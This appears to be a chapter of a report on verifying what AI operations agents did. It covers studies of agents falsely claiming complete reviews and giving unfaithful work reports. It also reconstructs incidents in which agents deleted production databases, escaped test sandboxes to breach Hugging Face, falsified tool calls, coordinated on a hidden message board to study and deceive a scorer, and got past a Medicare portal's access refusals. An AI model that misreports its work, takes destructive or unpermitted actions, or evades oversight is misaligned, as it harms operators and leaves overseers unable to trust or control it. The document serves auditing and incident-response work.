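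This source of evidence may not last. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could weaken it by rewarding shorter reasoning, training the reasoning to look acceptable, or building models that reason without text. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A team that changes its agent's model should not assume that the new model's reasoning is as informative as the old one's. OpenAI has said it will include monitorability results in the system cards (test reports) for its future leading models.

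### Reports of work that was never done

A summary can also misstate what the agent did, which is much easier to check than why it did it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, including the configuration of a company's infrastructure. All the files fitted within each model's context. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file reached the agent, then compared the files read with the agent's report.

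In 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents missed at least one file 67.9% of the time. These are the 774 incomplete reviews:

| What the report said about the missing files | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| It didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The reports were misleading in about 80% of incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs. The type of misleading report varied by model. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews but left the gap unmentioned in 54. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 61. Merely forbidding false claims in the prompt might not have improved Grok's reports much.

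Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted by the researchers about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. When agents were required to share the work with subagents, they read more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers agents' reports from real programming sessions. In a sample of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the session record contradicted or didn't support, and 100 contained two or more. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

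To learn what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers also examined 339 that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Some claims fit more than one category.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and said it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt |
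| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent kept only the line of a code checker's output that gave the number of files checked, then reported "All clean" |
| Unsupported explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound, though no test had isolated it |
| Evidence about the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent reported its fix "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to an older version |

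In most of these examples the agent had done real work, and its tests had passed. The last example would be especially dangerous during an incident, because an engineer who looked up the health check would find that it had passed and would also have to check which version it had tested.

After challenging one of these reports, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to get it corrected, and the agents spent a median of 5.6 minutes and an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools.

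A program can catch many of the errors first. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and about 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. But the researchers also labelled the test data themselves, so the detector and the labels may share some mistakes.

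An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents. Nine of the builders' reports lacked support, and in all nine the builder claimed to have completed the task. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which a builder admitted partial completion or failure. In 13 of 33 runs, an agent delivered by a builder also made at least one claim about its own work that contradicted its logs, the system's state or its output.

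These rates come from coding agents and may differ for operations agents. But agents repairing live systems also often declare success too early, so there is little reason to expect their reports to be much more reliable.

### Google's claim that every decision is auditable

Google displays AI Operator's chain of thought while the agent works, and an engineer can comment on each step or redirect the investigation. Google also stores every run in a database. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that "every autonomous decision becomes fully auditable" because Google displays the reasoning and stores traces of the actions.

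This is a reasonable goal for the actions if the traces are complete. The displayed reasoning is also useful before a change, because an engineer who reads "memory is flat" can check the graph and correct the agent.

The claim goes too far if "decision" includes the reason for it. A stored chain of thought is an exact record of what the model wrote, but it may not include everything that influenced the decision. For example, an old incident report could sway the agent without being mentioned in its reasoning, and the stored record wouldn't mention it either. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report no test of how often the displayed reasoning omits something that changed a decision.

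Google's nightly grading of the agent's reasoning doesn't show whether the reasoning affected the action, because a sound argument could earn a high grade even if it had no effect. Google's paper doesn't say whether the company also trains its models on those grades. If it does, the reasoning might come to look better while revealing less, a risk that Korbak and colleagues describe. Google could test faithfulness by replaying past incidents with and without a misleading report, then counting how often the reasoning mentions the report in cases where the report changed the mitigation.

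### Which claims to check against the record

An operator can treat an agent's explanation as a list of claims that need different kinds of evidence. For the payment rollback, the list might look like this:

| Agent's claim | What to check |
|---|---|
| "I checked memory on all fifty copies" | The tool calls, and whether the results covered all fifty |
| "Memory rose only on version 2.8.0" | The stored readings for both versions over the same period |
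| "I rolled back to 2.7.4 and payments are healthy" | The deployment log, and health measurements taken from 2.7.4 after the change |
| "The new cache caused the leak" | The code, or a test with the cache switched off |
| "I rolled back because memory was rising" | Repeated runs from the same point, with and without the memory readings |

The first three checks take little enough effort to run after every change, and a program can do most of the checking. The fourth matters mainly to whoever repairs the code. The last takes a lot of effort, and the record alone can't confirm the claim, although the order of the record's entries may show that it is false.

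Most incidents don't require these reruns. If the evidence supported a rollback and the service recovered, the team can keep the change without knowing exactly why the model proposed it. The incident report should then say that the agent gave rising memory use as its reason, and leave open whether that was why it proposed the rollback. The reruns are worthwhile when the team wants to let the agent roll back releases without approval, because an agent that was actually following an old report may propose the same rollback next time, even if memory use is flat.

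## Incidents in which an agent's actions had to be reconstructed

In the payment example, the team can check the agent's claims against a complete record. After real incidents, people have often had to work out what an agent did from social media posts, leaks to newspapers, another company's logs or the agent's own answers. There is enough public evidence to compare five cases between July 2025 and July 2026. Three involved coding or maintenance agents, and two involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing.

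### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025 an AI agent that writes and runs code on the Replit service deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr. Lemkin was trying out Replit and had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the data. Lemkin reported that the rollback did work in his posts of 18 July, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up data he could still restore. A list of available backups, fetched by a tool and stored in the record, would have settled the question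 in seconds.

Lemkin also asked the agent why the deletion had happened, and it answered that it "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Like any explanation a model writes afterwards, this is weak evidence of the cause.

Replit accepted that its agent was at fault. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. That separation would probably have prevented the loss, because an agent working on the development copy could not have reached the live data. NDTV reports that Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem. Without the postmortem's findings, the public account depends mostly on Lemkin's posts and the agent's answers.

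Repairing the damage can remove evidence. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback covers the "AI conversation context" as well as the database. A team in Lemkin's position should therefore save a copy of the agent's record before restoring anything.

### The argument over Kiro

In mid-December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China. It became public two months later, when the Financial Times linked it to Amazon's coding tool, Kiro. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the newspaper reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

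Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. It said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* adds that Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

The accounts from Amazon and its employees conflict less than the headlines suggest, because in both, someone could make a change to production that should have required more scrutiny. In the Financial Times text reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had broader permissions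 than expected.

Amazon's explanation that excessive permissions were the root cause is reasonable, because somebody could have corrected them beforehand. But it leaves open whether the agent chose badly. An engineer with excessive permissions could also delete a system, but might be less likely to. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is informative only if the company has compared mistakes made with and without them.

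AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. Records of the engineer's request, the agent's proposed plan, and any approval that followed could narrow the dispute. The audit log alone might not be enough if Kiro used the engineer's account.

A second event is even less clear. Amazon first said that it hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, then in a post called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, but Amazon didn't describe it in either one. Amazon also said in the post that it now requires peer review for production access, which the employees said was missing in December.

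### PocketOS and a written confession

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published on 25 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, writes that on the previous afternoon the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups with one call to its cloud provider, Railway.

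According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent found two credentials that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had come across, and PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed such a deletion.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* summarises the reply as an admission that the agent had skipped basic checks, assumed the wrong environment and acted on guesses. The Verge advises caution because some of the story comes from the chatbot. Railway's log could confirm the deletion and the token, and the agent's earlier tool calls could confirm that it made no checks, but neither could confirm that it was guessing.

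Reports also differ on the damage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes months of lost data and a 30-hour outage, while The Verge reported that the data was eventually recovered. Crane called his post a 30-hour timeline and wrote it about a day after the deletion. The 30 hours may be how long he had been dealing with the problem when he wrote, rather than how long the recovery took.

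Crane blamed "systemic failures" at the companies that supplied the AI and the cloud service. TechSpot points out that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure with production-level access. A record of the permissions Railway displayed when it issued the token would help to divide the responsibility. If they included deleting volumes, PocketOS could have known the token allowed it. A token without that permission would have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored under a separate account would have survived it.

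### How OpenAI discovered its agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym got out of their isolated environments. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. Two detailed reports describe how investigators reconstructed the breach. OpenAI's has 37 pages and an outside one has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents weren't doing maintenance work, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products normally use, so the breach doesn't indicate how often a maintenance agent would do something similar.

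There had been warnings. The technical report by OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May, approximately | A team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software repository |
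| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed after repairs |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate activity inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. Responders had seen the message board by 27 June, so better logging would not have been enough. They lacked a rule for halting every related run when agents leave their sandbox or start communicating without permission.

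Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. The two companies made the connection by comparing identifiers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange as his favourite detail.

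OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and later revised its description of the incident, for example adding that the agents had used four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are useful if dated, because readers can then see what a company knew at each point.

### Tracing the messages of 1,200 agents

OpenAI brought in three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the main message board. They reconstructed events in four steps:

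1. They reassembled 1.2 million entries from the board into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, with several thousand more that they couldn't classify.
2. They matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.
3. They estimated when each action took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
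4. They took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one, to measure how much was missing.

They concluded from the last step that their transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

On their first visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample leaves out agents that read the board and did nothing harmful, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the board's readers joined in. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by whether the agent had used the board.

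Some records may also be false. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler falsifications. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough access to edit it. The researchers think material changes were unlikely but can't rule them out. Continuously copying the board to a system the agents couldn't access would have removed this doubt.

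Three people couldn't read all of this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of free computing credit. These agents missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the reviewing agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers say they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

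### Why the finding on motive is hedged

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The usual explanation in July, which Fortune (2026) reported on the 29th, was that they had been looking for answers to the test.

Many of the tasks could not be solved in the permitted way. Agents had found another way to produce the right answer, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They hoped that files at Hugging Face would help them deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Network logs could not have revealed why the agents wanted the files, since an agent might download the same file to find an answer or to study the scorer.

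The researchers measured the motives by having an analysis agent label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
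| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two motives, so the conclusion depends on which was the main one. The analysis agent judged that the main motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers warn that the two are often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the labels carefully. A model's reasoning may also omit what influenced it. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still says that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks.

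The best way to test the explanation directly would be to rerun some agents from the moment before they joined, with the scorer's code already in their input, and count how many still attacked. The researchers couldn't do this because OpenAI had taken the sensible safety measure of deactivating the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents.

The terms of the investigation are another reason for caution. OpenAI set the dates, could remove non-public information, and limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* calls for the access and editorial independence that air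 accident investigators have.

The agreed questions did not cover how training produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to look for the training runs responsible, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Eighty-four days to an email about Medicare

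Another OpenAI agent got into an outside system before the Hugging Face breach, but the company found out later. On 18 June 2026, the agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got around the restriction, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials said the portal holds combined statistics, not patient records, and that they didn't believe the agent had reached personal information.

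OpenAI discovered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal on 11 August while investigating misbehaviour by its models. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and the agency informed Australia's cybersecurity authorities five days later. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI said that its models had taken unintended actions and that it was cooperating. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts to show that there were also delays in Canberra.

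The email came 84 days after the access. OpenAI didn't know about the access for the first 54 days, then knew for another 30 without telling the agency. An alert for any agent that keeps trying after a system refuses it access could have helped OpenAI find out sooner. A deadline for notifying affected organisations, and a named person to call, would have shortened the 30 days that followed.

The published accounts don't explain how the agent got in or what it wrote to the server. They also differ on whether three other government systems were affected. TechRadar reports that they may have been, while BOL News reports officials as saying that the agent's access there was authorised and limited to public information. Matching OpenAI's transcript of the run by time with the four systems' access logs should answer most of these questions. Australia's forensic investigation was still under way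 when these reports appeared.

### Delays, and the incidents nobody hears about

The table measures each delay from the agent's action where the dates allow it. For Hugging Face, the count starts on 11 July.

| Incident | Until someone noticed | Until a public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No exact time published | Two days from Lemkin's posts to Masad's reply |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | No exact time published | About two months |
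| PocketOS, April 2026 | A day at most | One day, from Crane |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Two days at most for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | 10 days for OpenAI's first statement, 46 for the full reports |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | 54 days | About 98 days, and still partial |

Crane noticed quickly because his customers couldn't work without the missing data. The Medicare portal kept running, so a check of its speed and error rate would have found nothing wrong. A team that relies only on service alerts will miss agent mistakes that don't disrupt a service, so the team also needs to compare what the agent did with what it was allowed to do.

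Quick explanations may also be poor. Crane published his explanation within about a day, but part of it came from the agent. The Hugging Face reports took 46 days and corrected the common account of the motive.

These five cases can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm. Each became public because a founder posted about it, employees spoke to a newspaper, a victim announced a breach, or a government objected. A company that restores its own database before customers notice has little reason to tell anyone. OpenAI found the Medicare access because it went looking, so similar access in runs that nobody reviewed would still be unknown. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of comparable tasks that agents finished without trouble, which nobody has published.

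Collections of incidents can also repeat early mistakes. The OECD entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which is partly AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. Anyone counting incidents from such a list should check the severe ones against the accounts of the people involved.
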